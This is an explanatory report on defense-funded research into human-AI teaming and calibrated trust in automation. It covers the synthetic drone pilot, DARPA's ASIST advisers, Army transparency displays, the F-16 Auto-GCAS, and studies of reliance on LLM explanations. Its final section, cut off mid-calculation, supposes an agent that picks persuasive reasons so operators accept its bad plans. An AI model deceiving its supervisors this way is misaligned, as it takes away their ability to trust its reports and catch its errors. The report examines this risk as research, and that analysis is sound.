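DARPA's program is easier to examine because it had a stated purpose. SIMPLEX, short for Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery, was meant to produce mathematical tools for analyzing scientific data, according to DARPA's program page, *SIMPLEX*. DARPA wanted researchers to be able to connect findings from different fields and form new hypotheses, for example about materials or drugs. The page doesn't mention human preferences or robots that learn from people.

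The 2016 paper's acknowledgments list both SIMPLEX and a contract with DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, which are probably the same award. SAM Daily's *Notice of Intent to Increase the Ceiling on N66001-15-C-4032* (2016) describes another SIMPLEX contract, whose number begins the same way. The Navy's contracting office in San Diego awarded that contract for the Defense Sciences Office in April 2015.

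SIMPLEX was a program for analyzing scientific data, so its managers are unlikely to have asked for a theory of how robots should learn what people want. The money may instead have paid for some of the researchers' time, part of which they spent on a problem of their own. Russell had been writing about inverse reinforcement learning since 1998, long before SIMPLEX began. The 2016 paper opens with a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener about machines with the wrong purpose, and its practical examples are self-driving cars, personal assistants and robots that work with people. Fern, Tadepalli and others from the Oregon State group that developed trajectory queries had earlier modeled a computer assistant that infers a user's goal, and their model is one of the paper's closest predecessors.

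The connection may be closer. SIMPLEX planned to test its tools in several fields, including "autonomous systems". In DARPA's *New Mathematical Tools Seen as Key to Maximizing Value of Scientific Data* (2014), program manager Reza Ghanadan says the objective is to represent "complex forms of knowledge in computable form". What a person wants could count as such knowledge, and Berkeley may have made a proposal along these lines. But an objective this broad would have left the choice of problem mostly to the researchers.

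The off-switch paper also suggests that DARPA's money wasn't essential. The same four researchers wrote it in the same year, based it on the same game and acknowledged no defense agency. But the theory already existed by then, so the off-switch paper doesn't show that the first paper would have appeared as soon without DARPA.

DARPA was a small funder of Russell's work. Open Philanthropy put his other funding in 2016 at about $280,000 from DARPA, $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. With the center's founding grant, the total was about $7.7 million, of which DARPA supplied less than 4%. Open Philanthropy only listed topics that the center might study, so it didn't dictate the research either. But it chose Russell because he already worked on the risks of AI, so it had more influence over the subject than a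 program on scientific data did.

The center's philanthropic funding later grew. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years. The Navy still helped pay for the Overcooked follow-up a year later, so the renewal didn't end defense funding for the center's collaborators.

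## Software as a member of the team: the synthetic teammate and ASIST

Most of the Berkeley studies involve one machine and one person. Soldiers and aircrews usually work in larger groups, where people have different jobs and each knows things the others need. Two defense projects tried to add software to such groups. The first had a program fill one of the three roles in a drone crew. The second, DARPA's Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), had programs watch a team of three people and advise them.

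### A program in the pilot's seat

The synthetic teammate was a program that flew a simulated drone and typed messages to its human crewmates. Scientists at the Air Force Research Laboratory built it, so a defense agency did much of the research itself as well as funding it. From 2011 to 2016, the Office of Naval Research paid Nancy Cooke's group in Arizona to test the program with people. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) gives practical reasons for wanting the program, which would reduce the number of people needed for experiments and training exercises and might eventually coach a crew or serve in one.

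In each 40-minute mission, the crew has to photograph 11 or 12 targets. The navigator plans the route and tells the pilot about the next target. The pilot flies there and agrees with the photographer on a height and speed. The photographer takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good enough to move on. The crew communicates only by text chat. Cooke thinks that a team's performance depends more on how its members exchange information than on what each of them knows, so her group counted and classified the messages as well as the photographs.

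The program, which runs on ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory, attention and skill, has about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. In 120 test runs with simple programs as its crewmates, it scored 889 out of 1,000, well above the average human pilot. It had more trouble with people's messages, so the researchers had the navigator and photographer adapt their writing to the program by following templates. A navigator had to write out a speed limit as a full sentence, for example, because the program might not understand "A=50-200".

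Thirty crews took part in the main experiment, with 70 people in all. In ten crews, the pilot was a novice, like the other members. In the other twenty, the pilot was either the program or an experimenter who knew the task well and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time.

| Average | Program as pilot | Novice as pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
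| Crew's score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates per mission | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Crews with the program scored about as well as crews of novices, and the 44-point gap could be due to chance. But the program was clearly a worse pilot than a novice, and its crews took longer over each target. In four missions it also stopped responding to its crewmates, and the researchers filled in the missing scores with statistical estimates. These estimates probably overstate the program's performance, because a pilot who stopped responding on a real flight would be a disaster.

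Cooke and colleagues conclude that crews with the program relied too much on asking for information and too little on offering it. Their counts support the claim about offering better than the claim about asking. These crews sent the fewest status updates, but they also asked about each other's status only five or six times per mission, less often than the other crews did. Notably, the crews with the program didn't improve. The number of these questions they asked hardly changed, while novice crews went from about 14 in the first mission to 7 in the last, presumably because the novices had learned to tell each other things in advance.

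The experimenter's crews scored 60% higher than the novices' crews. Better flying may explain some of the difference, but the result suggests that one member who asks for and gives information at the right moment can help a whole team. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) later presented the same three-way comparison in a journal article, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, co-authored by Christopher Myers of the Air Force laboratory.

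### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's funding call for the program, *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* (2019), starts from the premise that AI has made little progress in understanding people. DARPA wanted agents with a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe and want, including when they are mistaken. Such an agent should notice, for example, that a medic is heading for a corridor because nobody has told her it is blocked. Aptima, the company that ran the tests, described an agent that follows a rescue team's conversation, works out what the members don't know, and tells them only that.

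The program was to last four years. Agents would work with one person in the first phase, several in the second, and a team of specialists in the third. DARPA planned two tests per phase, run by an organization separate from those that built the agents. It also paid social scientists to propose theories of teamwork and to register their predictions before each test. It excluded proposals for robots or new sensors. Elliott and Sandberg (2021), in *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)*, class the program as basic research.

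*Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the program grew to 320 people from 31 organizations. It also cites work from 2018 on giving machines a theory of mind about other machines, so the basic idea was older than DARPA's call. But few of these groups would have built advisers for the same rescue game without DARPA, which largely chose the problem and the tests.

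### Guessing what people know

The tests took place in Minecraft, a video game set in a world made of blocks. Teams of three searched a damaged building for victims, and each player had somewhat different information. In the program's second study, 64 teams (192 people) played while agents from six research groups watched. The agents only had to make predictions and inferences about the players, and did not yet give advice.

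One test used marker blocks, which players placed to tell each other what was in a room. Two players had the same key to the markers, but the third player's key swapped "no victim" and "regular victim". An agent that assumed everyone read the markers correctly would expect this player to skip a room marked empty, but the player would think someone inside needed help. The agents had to work out who had which key and predict whether a player would enter a room after seeing someone else's marker. In two other tests, they had to infer which map a player had and predict the team's final score.

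On average, the agents did better than chance on all four tests, but people who watched the same missions did better than the agents. No agent was reliably the best, although the groups used very different methods, from neural networks to programs that interpret behavior as a story.

### Did the advice help?

In the third study, the agents could send text messages to the players. Each team had a medic, an engineer who cleared rubble, and a transporter who moved victims quickly. Each team played two 17-minute missions. *TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues, 2026) counts 111 teams in the public data. Each team had one of six AI advisers, a human adviser, or no adviser. That makes about 14 teams per condition, so only a large effect would have been easy to detect.

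The results show no sign of a large benefit. Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) report in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* that even human advisers didn't significantly improve performance. The 13 teams that worked with their own AI adviser, built mainly at the University of Southern California, had the worst mission scores. These teams had also done worse on earlier tests of gaming skill, so the adviser may not have caused the low scores. It sent fewer messages than any other adviser and had a model of teamwork but not of the rescue task.

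Pynadath and colleagues also checked what happened after each kind of message. When the adviser pointed out that a player was ignoring teammates' requests, this happened less often afterward in 12 of 18 missions. If improvement were as likely as not, a result at least that good would occur by chance about 12% of the time. When the adviser suggested that someone help a player with many unanswered requests, the problem eased in only 2 of 20.

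In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the messages from all six AI advisers by content and compared them with the scores in the second mission.

| Kind of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Useful facts, such as where a victim is | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Mission status, such as time left | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Encouragement | 30.2% | −0.24 |

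The advisers sent over nine times as much encouragement as useful facts. One team received "Keep going! Do your best teamwork." 38 times in 15 minutes. The correlations don't prove that the encouragement was distracting, though it plausibly was. An adviser might encourage a team because it is doing badly, and the advisers that sent far more encouragement than others may have had weaker teams.

Teams without an adviser did better than those with AI advice. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues argue that this is because stronger teams ended up without an adviser. They sorted the missions into eight groups by the words players used. The groups differed in average score, and the worst group included no missions without an adviser. But the AI advisers were already sending messages when players used those words, and the same analysis found that all six AI advisers changed how teams' conversations developed,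 while human advisers made no detectable difference. Advice could therefore have put some teams in the worse groups. The skill tests that players took before the missions are better evidence of uneven teams, but Pynadath and colleagues mention them only for their own adviser.

The fourth study moved to bomb disposal and was much larger. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) analyzes 1,095 missions by teams drawn from 276 people, one of whom played 131 times. Many bombs needed tools of three colors in the right order, but each player could carry only two colors, so players had to help each other. The two AI advisers could point out gaps in what players had told one another, but the designers kept them from solving the task or telling players where to go. The analysis covers what players thought of their teams and advisers, and doesn't show whether the advice raised scores.

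ASIST therefore produced agents that could infer something about what people knew, but there was little evidence that the agents' advice helped. Looking back in ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), Fouse, one of the researchers, called AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time "a bit limited".

### Learning about people and learning from them

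DARPA expected ASIST's agents to learn over time what good teamwork looks like and to build a profile of each person. *DARPA ASIST*, a project page from the University of Central Florida, one of the grantees, goes further and describes a future in which soldiers and machines "learn from each other".

The agents did less than this. Pynadath and colleagues' adviser used a diagram of how features of a team affect each other. For example, an anxious player lowered the adviser's estimate of how well the team would handle stress. The researchers drew the links and set their strengths by hand, with "significant guesswork". During a mission, the adviser only revised its estimates of the team. Suppose it starts out thinking that a team is equally likely to be well or badly coordinated, and that requests go unanswered 20% of the time in good teams and 60% in bad ones. After one unanswered request,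 the probability of a badly coordinated team is

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75,

and after a second it is 0.9. (The numbers are invented.) The adviser has learned something about this team, but the 20% and 60% stay as the designers set them, even if they are wrong.

Some of the other agents had parts that could learn, such as one that estimated each player's ability. In the second study, the agents' guesses became somewhat more accurate during a mission. But the advisers got a lot of information before play began, from surveys of players' gaming experience and sense of direction, and from a test of how well players read emotions in photographs of eyes.

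People had little opportunity to teach the agents. In the fourth study, players could answer an adviser only by choosing from replies it supplied, so they couldn't explain why its advice was wrong. In TAMER and DAgger, by contrast, a person's response changes what the machine does next time. The synthetic pilot also showed no sign of learning from its crew. Its score fell between the first and fourth missions, while the novice pilots' scores rose.

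### Is "teammate" the right word?

When ASIST began, FedScoop called AI a pretty good tool but not a good teammate, which DARPA hoped to change. Critics think the aim itself is mistaken. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007) that robots lack a sense of self and humanlike mental models, so people will find them untrustworthy and reject them as team members. They recommended looking for other ways to organize people and robots. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued that designers should build powerful tools that people control, because calling machines teammates leads designers to imitate people and makes it less clear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

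Teaming researchers reply with a modest definition of a team member. In *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork*, an agent counts as one if it has its own role, contributes to the team's performance and has some freedom to make its own decisions. The paper adds that software has mostly been a tool for carrying out tasks, but a teammate must also communicate and understand what the others are thinking.

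By this definition, the synthetic pilot was a teammate, though a poor one, because the crew couldn't fly without it. ASIST's advisers are harder to classify. They could choose what to say, but they had no job that the team depended on, so "coach" would describe them better. The definition doesn't resolve Shneiderman's concern about how the word "teammate" affects designers and users. A program can send a medic a timely warning without being called a teammate.

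Before testing the synthetic pilot, Cooke and colleagues ran 20 all-human crews and told the navigators and photographers in half of them that the pilot was a computer. Those navigators and photographers rated the pilot more highly as a team member than their counterparts in the other crews did. They also seem to have given the pilot more orders. Their crews made 696 suggestions in all, compared with 511 in the other crews, though this difference could be due to chance. Most of them said afterward that they had suspected the pilot was human, but they were asked what was practically a leading question. In the bomb-disposal study, players in high-scoring teams thought better of their team than other players did, but no better of their AI adviser, perhaps because they didn't consider it part of the team.

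Feeling like a team may not improve performance much. *Who/What is My Teammate?* (2021) compared human, mixed and all-AI teams in a simulated emergency, and found that people's sense of thinking as a team didn't predict how well the team performed. The critics seem right that "teammate" overstates what these programs did. Thinking of software as a teammate was still useful to researchers, because it led them to measure whether the software gives people the information they need, which a test of the software alone would miss.

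### What others took over, and what came next

Civilian research on coordination between people and AI doesn't seem to have needed ASIST. The Berkeley group published its first Overcooked study in 2019, the year of DARPA's call. ASIST's most reusable products are its public data and its open-source Minecraft software. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (Asiala, McCarthy and Huang, 2023) assessed two versions of that software alongside tests based on Overcooked. Even this reuse was close to defense, because the assessment was meant to find a testbed for Sonalysts, a company that wanted to study human-AI teams and had asked military experts what the testbed should include. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues used the public data to look for early signs of trouble. From the first tenth of a mission's conversation, their program picked the right one of the eight groups 47% of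 the time, about three times the accuracy of always guessing the most common group.

Language models have since removed one of the main obstacles, which was understanding teammates' messages. A current model would easily understand "A=50-200", and players could answer an adviser in their own words. The model would still have to decide when a message is worth interrupting the players, which was the harder problem for ASIST's advisers.

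DARPA's next program in this area, *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (EMHAT), uses language models to simulate human teammates. The program page describes simulated teammates with varied characters, which researchers can pair with an AI system on tasks that resemble military ones. Researchers would measure how often the team completes its task, compared with a baseline, and whether the AI adapts to the simulated person's behavior. This would be much cheaper than recruiting hundreds of players.

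Work so far has mostly examined how to build such stand-ins and whether they are realistic. In *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) used ASIST's recordings to look for features of conversation that are associated with trust in an AI adviser, so that simulated people could reproduce them. They warn that language models may not answer questionnaires as people do, and that many simulations preserve the order of events but not their timing. The missing timing is a serious gap for research on when to interrupt someone.

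VirT-Lab, which DARPA also helped fund, lets a researcher describe a team and its surroundings in ordinary language and watch language models simulate the team on a map. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) compares VirT-Lab's results with those of real rescue teams and concludes that the system is realistic enough for studying how teams work. SRI's *Designing better human-machine teams* describes another use of language models, in which they help decide which tasks should go to people and which to machines.

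DARPA's page for EMHAT gives no findings, and none of this work shows that a language model is a better teammate for real people than ASIST's advisers were. Simulated people may also be a poor guide to how well a language model would work with real ones. The synthetic pilot scored 889 when its crewmates were programs and 608 when they were people. A simulated crew can show whether a real crew would catch an AI's mistakes only if it overlooks the same things a real crew would.

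## When operators should rely on a machine: defense research on trust

Players in DARPA's ASIST experiments could follow or ignore their AI adviser, and the right choice depended on how good its advice was. People who fly planes or direct drones face the same decision with more at stake. Defense agencies have funded research on this decision since at least the early 1990s, mostly under the heading of trust. Nearly all of this research assumes that a machine may be wrong but won't deliberately mislead anyone, which was a safe assumption for autopilots but is less so for current AI.

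### Misuse and disuse

On April 2, 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Iraq shot down a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers brought to ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired a few seconds later. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) reports that investigators partly blamed the operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", which their training had encouraged.

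In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley call this kind of overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". They trace much disuse to false alarms, which are common when designers don't account for how rare the danger is. As a hypothetical example, suppose a warning light detects 99% of engine fires and comes on by mistake in 1% of flights without one. If one flight in 10,000 has a fire, about 99 of every 100 warnings are false, and a crew will soon learn to ignore the light. Parasuraman and Riley also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave people with the remaining tasks, whether or not people can do them well.

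Experience doesn't reliably keep people from relying too much on automation. Konaev and colleagues describe a simulator study in which 25 pilots received an automated warning of an engine fire while all their other instruments looked normal. Every pilot shut the engine down. The pilots also missed 55% of other automation failures, and the more experienced ones were less likely to notice them.

### How trust became a funded subject

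It is unclear who paid for the 1997 paper. Parasuraman worked at the Catholic University of America and Riley at Honeywell, which makes aircraft equipment. But Parasuraman's group had already worked for the Navy, which wanted principles for cockpits that shift tasks between pilot and machine. The group wrote two reports for the Naval Air Warfare Center, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991) and *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992). Michael Barnes, a co-author of the second report, later brought Jessie Chen into the Army's research on robots.

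The Office of Naval Research also supported a 1998 conference, which Scerbo (1998) documents in *Third International Conference on Automation Technology and Human Performance*. The Army Research Laboratory published *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), which starts from the distinction between misuse and disuse.

The theory that later defense projects relied on most, however, had a civilian sponsor. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) acknowledges only the National Science Foundation. It defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that someone else or a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is what the person then does, and it doesn't always match their trust. For example, an operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on.

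Lee and See argue that people base their trust in a machine on its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Besides calibration, they describe two other ways trust can fit a machine's abilities, resolution and specificity. Resolution is whether trust changes enough when ability does. If a driver's confidence in a navigation aid ranges only from 70% to 75% while the aid's accuracy ranges from 50% to 95%, the resolution is poor even though the average is about right. Specificity is whether people trust particular functions at particular times or just the machine as a whole.

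The Air Force then made trust a separate research program. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), a set of slides about the Air Force Research Laboratory, lists workshops on trust from 2009 onward. A 2012 workshop brought together 40 experts from universities, industry and government, and a basic research initiative and several grants followed. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funds work by the laboratory's own scientists and by universities through its Trust and Influence portfolio. In recent projects, for instance, researchers studied whether people react differently when a robot lets them down than when a person does, and whether it helps if a robot states its intentions toward them.

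The Army worked partly through alliances that joined its laboratory with companies and universities. Its robotics alliance developed software for giving a small robot simple orders, such as to find the back door of a building. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes a related test of speech recognition that shows why soldiers might find such a robot hard to judge. Commercial software recognized 70% to 80% of commands with only a small vocabulary, but about 5% when a much larger vocabulary was added to it. A soldier who had seen only the first setup would trust the second far too much.

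Konaev and colleagues found that few US military programs on AI or autonomy studied trust directly. Most aimed to make the machine more reliable or easier to understand, on the assumption that appropriate trust would follow.

### How to measure calibration

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a machine, but the answers can be misleading. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency toward automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low noticed only 18.7%. In other experiments, people said they preferred automated help to human help but ignored it more often.

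A better measure uses two rates, how often a person accepts the machine's advice when it is right, and how often the person rejects it when it is wrong. If the machine is right with probability p, the person's share of correct decisions is

p × (rate of accepting right advice) + (1 − p) × (rate of rejecting wrong advice),

provided that there are only two options, so that rejecting wrong advice means choosing the right one.

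Suppose a machine gets a friendlier voice and people come to trust it more, although its advice hasn't changed. These invented numbers show what might happen:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accept right advice | 80% | 95% |
| Reject wrong advice | 70% | 40% |
| Correct decisions if the machine is right 63% of the time | 76% | 75% |
| Correct decisions if it is right 90% of the time | 79% | 89.5% |

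If all mistakes count equally, more trust slightly hurts people who work with the worse machine and helps those who work with the better one. In the "after" column, people with the better machine accept 6 wrong recommendations per 100 decisions, up from 3, and reject 4.5 right ones, down from 18. But if accepting a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the extra trust raises the total harm from 33 units to 34.5.

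A change that only makes people more trusting or more suspicious will improve either how often they accept good advice or how often they reject bad advice, and worsen the other. To improve both, a change must help people tell good advice from bad. The Army hoped that having machines explain themselves would do this.

### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

In 2014, Chen and her colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what an agent should show its supervisor. At level 1, the display shows what the agent is doing and planning. Level 2 adds the agent's reasons, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds what the agent expects to happen and how uncertain that is. The model borrows from Lee's account of purpose, process and performance, which came from civilian-funded work.

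A Pentagon initiative on autonomy paid for tests of the model in a simulated base defense. In the first test, by Mercado and colleagues, college students supervised a group of drones and other unmanned vehicles. Each student worked through 24 scenarios, eight with each of three amounts of explanation. In each scenario, an agent proposed plan A and offered plan B as the alternative, and the students also received alerts bearing on which plan was right. Barnes and colleagues report that the agent's preferred plan was right in 63% of the scenarios.

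Misuse and disuse both fell when the display included the agent's reasons, and performance was best when it also included the expected results. People accepted more good plans and rejected more bad ones, which more trust alone couldn't have achieved. They also said they trusted the agent more, and they took no longer to decide. But with eight scenarios and a 63% success rate, each student saw only about five right plans and three wrong ones. One different answer on a wrong plan would change a student's rate of rejecting wrong plans by about a third, so the result depends on averaging over many students.

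A second experiment, by Stowers and colleagues, separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Students again did best with all the information, most clearly in rejecting wrong plans, but this time they took longer to decide. The effect on trust is less clear. Barnes and colleagues found no significant rise on the trust scales when the display included uncertainty, while *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later review of the Army's work, reports more trust specifically in the machine's ability to analyze information.

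Displaying uncertainty didn't always help. In another project, people watched for threats while monitoring a simulated robotic mule that carried a squad's supplies. They understood and trusted the mule most when the display showed its plans, reasons and predictions. Also showing its uncertainty brought no further benefit. The type of display explained about 10% of the variation in trust ratings. Here, too, the researchers measured understanding and stated trust, not whether people accepted good decisions and rejected bad ones.

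More information can make operators complacent again. In an experiment with RoboLeader, an agent that helps a person manage a convoy, one group of participants was told only that the agent recommended a new route. A second group also got a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead". A third got the reason and the age of the report, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". The reason alone made people less likely to approve bad recommendations. People who also saw the report's age performed about as badly as those given no reason, perhaps because they couldn't tell whether an hour-old report of fog still mattered.

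The two groups that performed worse also said they trusted the agent more, so anyone choosing a display by stated trust would have picked one of the two with worse results.

In a second RoboLeader experiment, people could see information about both routes for themselves. Giving them the agent's reasons then made little difference overall and seemed to hurt people who were prone to complacency. So explanations may be most useful when people know little about the situation, which is also when they are least able to check them.

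The evidence was also still limited when the Army began to build on it. DST Group, Australia's defense research agency, counted only five studies that had varied the agent's transparency. These studies used simulations in which the displays accurately showed how the agent had reached its recommendation.

### Pilots and the F-16's ground-collision system

The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which takes control of an F-16 when the plane is about to hit the ground. It rolls the plane upright and pulls up, then gives back control. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into terrain because they have lost track of where they are or have passed out. Engineers had been working on the system since at least 1983, and pilots fiercely resisted it, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021).

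The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded an early study of trust in the system. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues examined the test pilots who flew with the system before it reached ordinary squadrons. Lyons, Ho and colleagues link these pilots' trust partly to the chance to test the system and see its reliability demonstrated. According to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, the early study also produced questions for designing trustworthy automation. A longer study of operational pilots then used them.

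*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) covers the first year of that study. Lyons gives an overview of three years, in which the researchers reached about 500 F-16 pilots. The activation rate he reports appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
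| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Activation rate | about 10% | about 20% | about 34% |
| Trust | Very mixed, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high |

In the first year, many pilots knew little about the system, early faults made them uneasy, and some units flew with it switched off. Pilots changed their minds mostly because they saw evidence that it worked. A video of the system saving a student pilot became famous among F-16 crews, and a later video showed it saving a student and an instructor. Two cockpit features also helped. Chevrons on the display move toward each other as the system gets close to taking over, so pilots can see it coming. Pilots can also start a similar recovery by pressing a button, and instructors had them practice this, which made the maneuver familiar.

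Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* reports that the system had saved four pilots since 2014. Given that record, flying with it switched off was probably disuse, and the rise in trust was probably justified.

But the study measured whether pilots came to trust the system, not whether they trusted it the right amount. Nobody compared their confidence with the system's actual error rate in different kinds of flying. Videos of saves are also a biased sample, since saves become widely known while few people outside the unit hear about unneeded pull-ups. The number of pilots answering the survey fell by almost half, and pilots who disliked the system may have been more likely to drop out.

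By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training for strafing, where they dive toward a target on the ground. This was a small sign of a new kind of reliance. It may be a sensible use of good information, but it could also lead pilots to treat a last-resort system as a guide to how low they can fly, which would be misuse of the kind Parasuraman and Riley describe. The researchers deserve credit for giving their results to the engineers, who by that year were working on a fix for unnecessary activations.

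PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a later experiment in which fighter pilots supervised several drones, one of which was unreliable. The pilots distrusted that drone without losing trust in the others, which suggests that pilots' trust can have the specificity that Lee and See recommend. The unreliable drone also added to their workload. Lyons, one of the researchers, cautioned that this single study needed replication.

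### Trust in a dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program set out to increase pilots' trust in AI by having it handle dogfights, one of the most demanding tasks in flying. In August 2020, AI software from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. In 2023, AI software flew a modified F-16 against a human-piloted F-16.

To measure trust, ACE researchers used an L-29 training jet fitted with sensors that recorded the pilot's physical reactions and where the pilot was looking. Software directed the plane's maneuvers while the pilot managed a larger simulated battle. A pilot who keeps looking up to check the maneuvers presumably trusts the software less than one who concentrates on the battle.

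Unlike a questionnaire, gaze tracking records what pilots do without interrupting them. Other researchers have found that gaze can be used to track trust in real time, and have had pilots give a running score for their trust during a mission. But gaze shows only how much a pilot checks the software. A pilot who never looks up may be right to trust it if it is flying well, but is in danger if it isn't. To measure calibration, researchers would also have to know when the software was about to make a mistake, then see whether pilots checked more at those moments.

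Lyons names ACE among the programs in which his laboratory studied trust, but gives no results. DARPA has publicly described how the software flew in much more detail than how much the pilots trusted it. So although ACE provides good evidence that AI can dogfight, it provides little evidence about when pilots should let it do so.

### Machines that explain themselves or report their own competence

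DARPA announced its Explainable AI (XAI) program in 2016. Neural networks had become much more accurate than older methods, but nobody could easily see why they reached a particular answer. DARPA paid for models that would be easier to explain, ways to present the explanations, and psychological research on what makes an explanation useful.

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports mixed results from the program's user tests. People preferred a system that explained its decisions to one that didn't, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for the AI's help to matter, and the effort of reading an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, which suggests that some explanations help people reject bad advice. People's preference for explanations is weaker evidence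 that explanations help, as the RoboLeader results show.

Another DARPA program, Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), announced in 2019, aimed more directly at helping operators decide when to rely on a machine. For that decision, they may not need to know how the machine works, only how well it performs in the current conditions. DARPA wanted systems that would keep estimating this and tell their human partners. According to I-Connect007, program manager Jiangying Zhou gave the example of a person choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One can tell people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other is 99% accurate but has made fewer than 100 attempts.

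The choice in Zhou's example is easier than it is meant to be. If the second car was right 98 times out of 99, its true accuracy is very likely between 94.5% and almost 100%, which is better than 90%. The smaller number of attempts matters more if the conditions in those 99 tests were unlike tonight's, and a machine may be unable to detect the difference. A car that has never encountered a flooded road might not detect that it is on one. A machine's self-report is therefore least dependable in unfamiliar situations, which is when people most need it.

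The announcement describes what DARPA hoped for and does not show that the idea worked. A convincing test would check whether a system that reports 90% confidence is right about 90% of the time in conditions its designers didn't choose. It would also check whether people who see the confidence reports accept more of the system's good decisions and reject more of its bad ones.

### Chatbots and persuasive explanations

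Civilian researchers have adopted the terms misuse, disuse and appropriate reliance, and they measure reliance by the same two rates. Their results are less favorable to explanations than those of the Army's first drone experiments. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI's recommendations than without them. Explanations did not improve their performance further, because they made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

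The Army's students may have done better because the alerts gave them separate information about which plan was right, so they could check the agent's reasons against it. Someone unsure of the answer to a law school question has only the explanation to judge by, and a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can be convincing.

Language models make this problem harder because they can produce an explanation for almost any answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 people who answered questions with a model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions are useful evidence for the reader, but developers will try to remove them, and doing so could improve a model's consistency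 more than its accuracy.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the idea behind CAML. People overestimated how accurate a model's answers were, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve the answers. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. This supports DARPA's assumption that a machine's estimate of its own competence can be useful, at least when the confidence it reports matches its internal confidence.

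### If the machine's account of itself is false

Lee and See saw a limit to comparing trust in machines with trust between people. Trust between people depends most on the other person's intentions, including whether they have a motive to lie. Automation has no intentions, they wrote, though its design reflects its designers' intentions. On this view, an operator needs to ask only whether the machine works and whether its designers meant well.

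The Army's researchers took a similar view. Barnes and colleagues write that an agent is "always subordinate" to its human supervisor, as a soldier is to a commander, but they worry that it might misunderstand an order. Konaev and colleagues also warn that an enemy could tamper with a system's training data or trick its sensors. Their recommended research directions don't include the separate problem of a system that deceives people about itself because this helps it reach a goal.

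Such a system would turn transparency against the operator. Suppose an agent is right 63% of the time, as in the first drone experiment. Suppose also that its display gives convincing reasons for 90% of its good plans and 30% of its bad ones. An operator who accepts a plan whenever the reasons are convincing will be right

0.63 × 0.9 + 0.37 × 0.7 = 0.826,

or about 83% of the time. Now suppose the agent picks its reasons for their effect on the operator, so that 90% of its bad plans come with convincing reasons too. The same operator is then right

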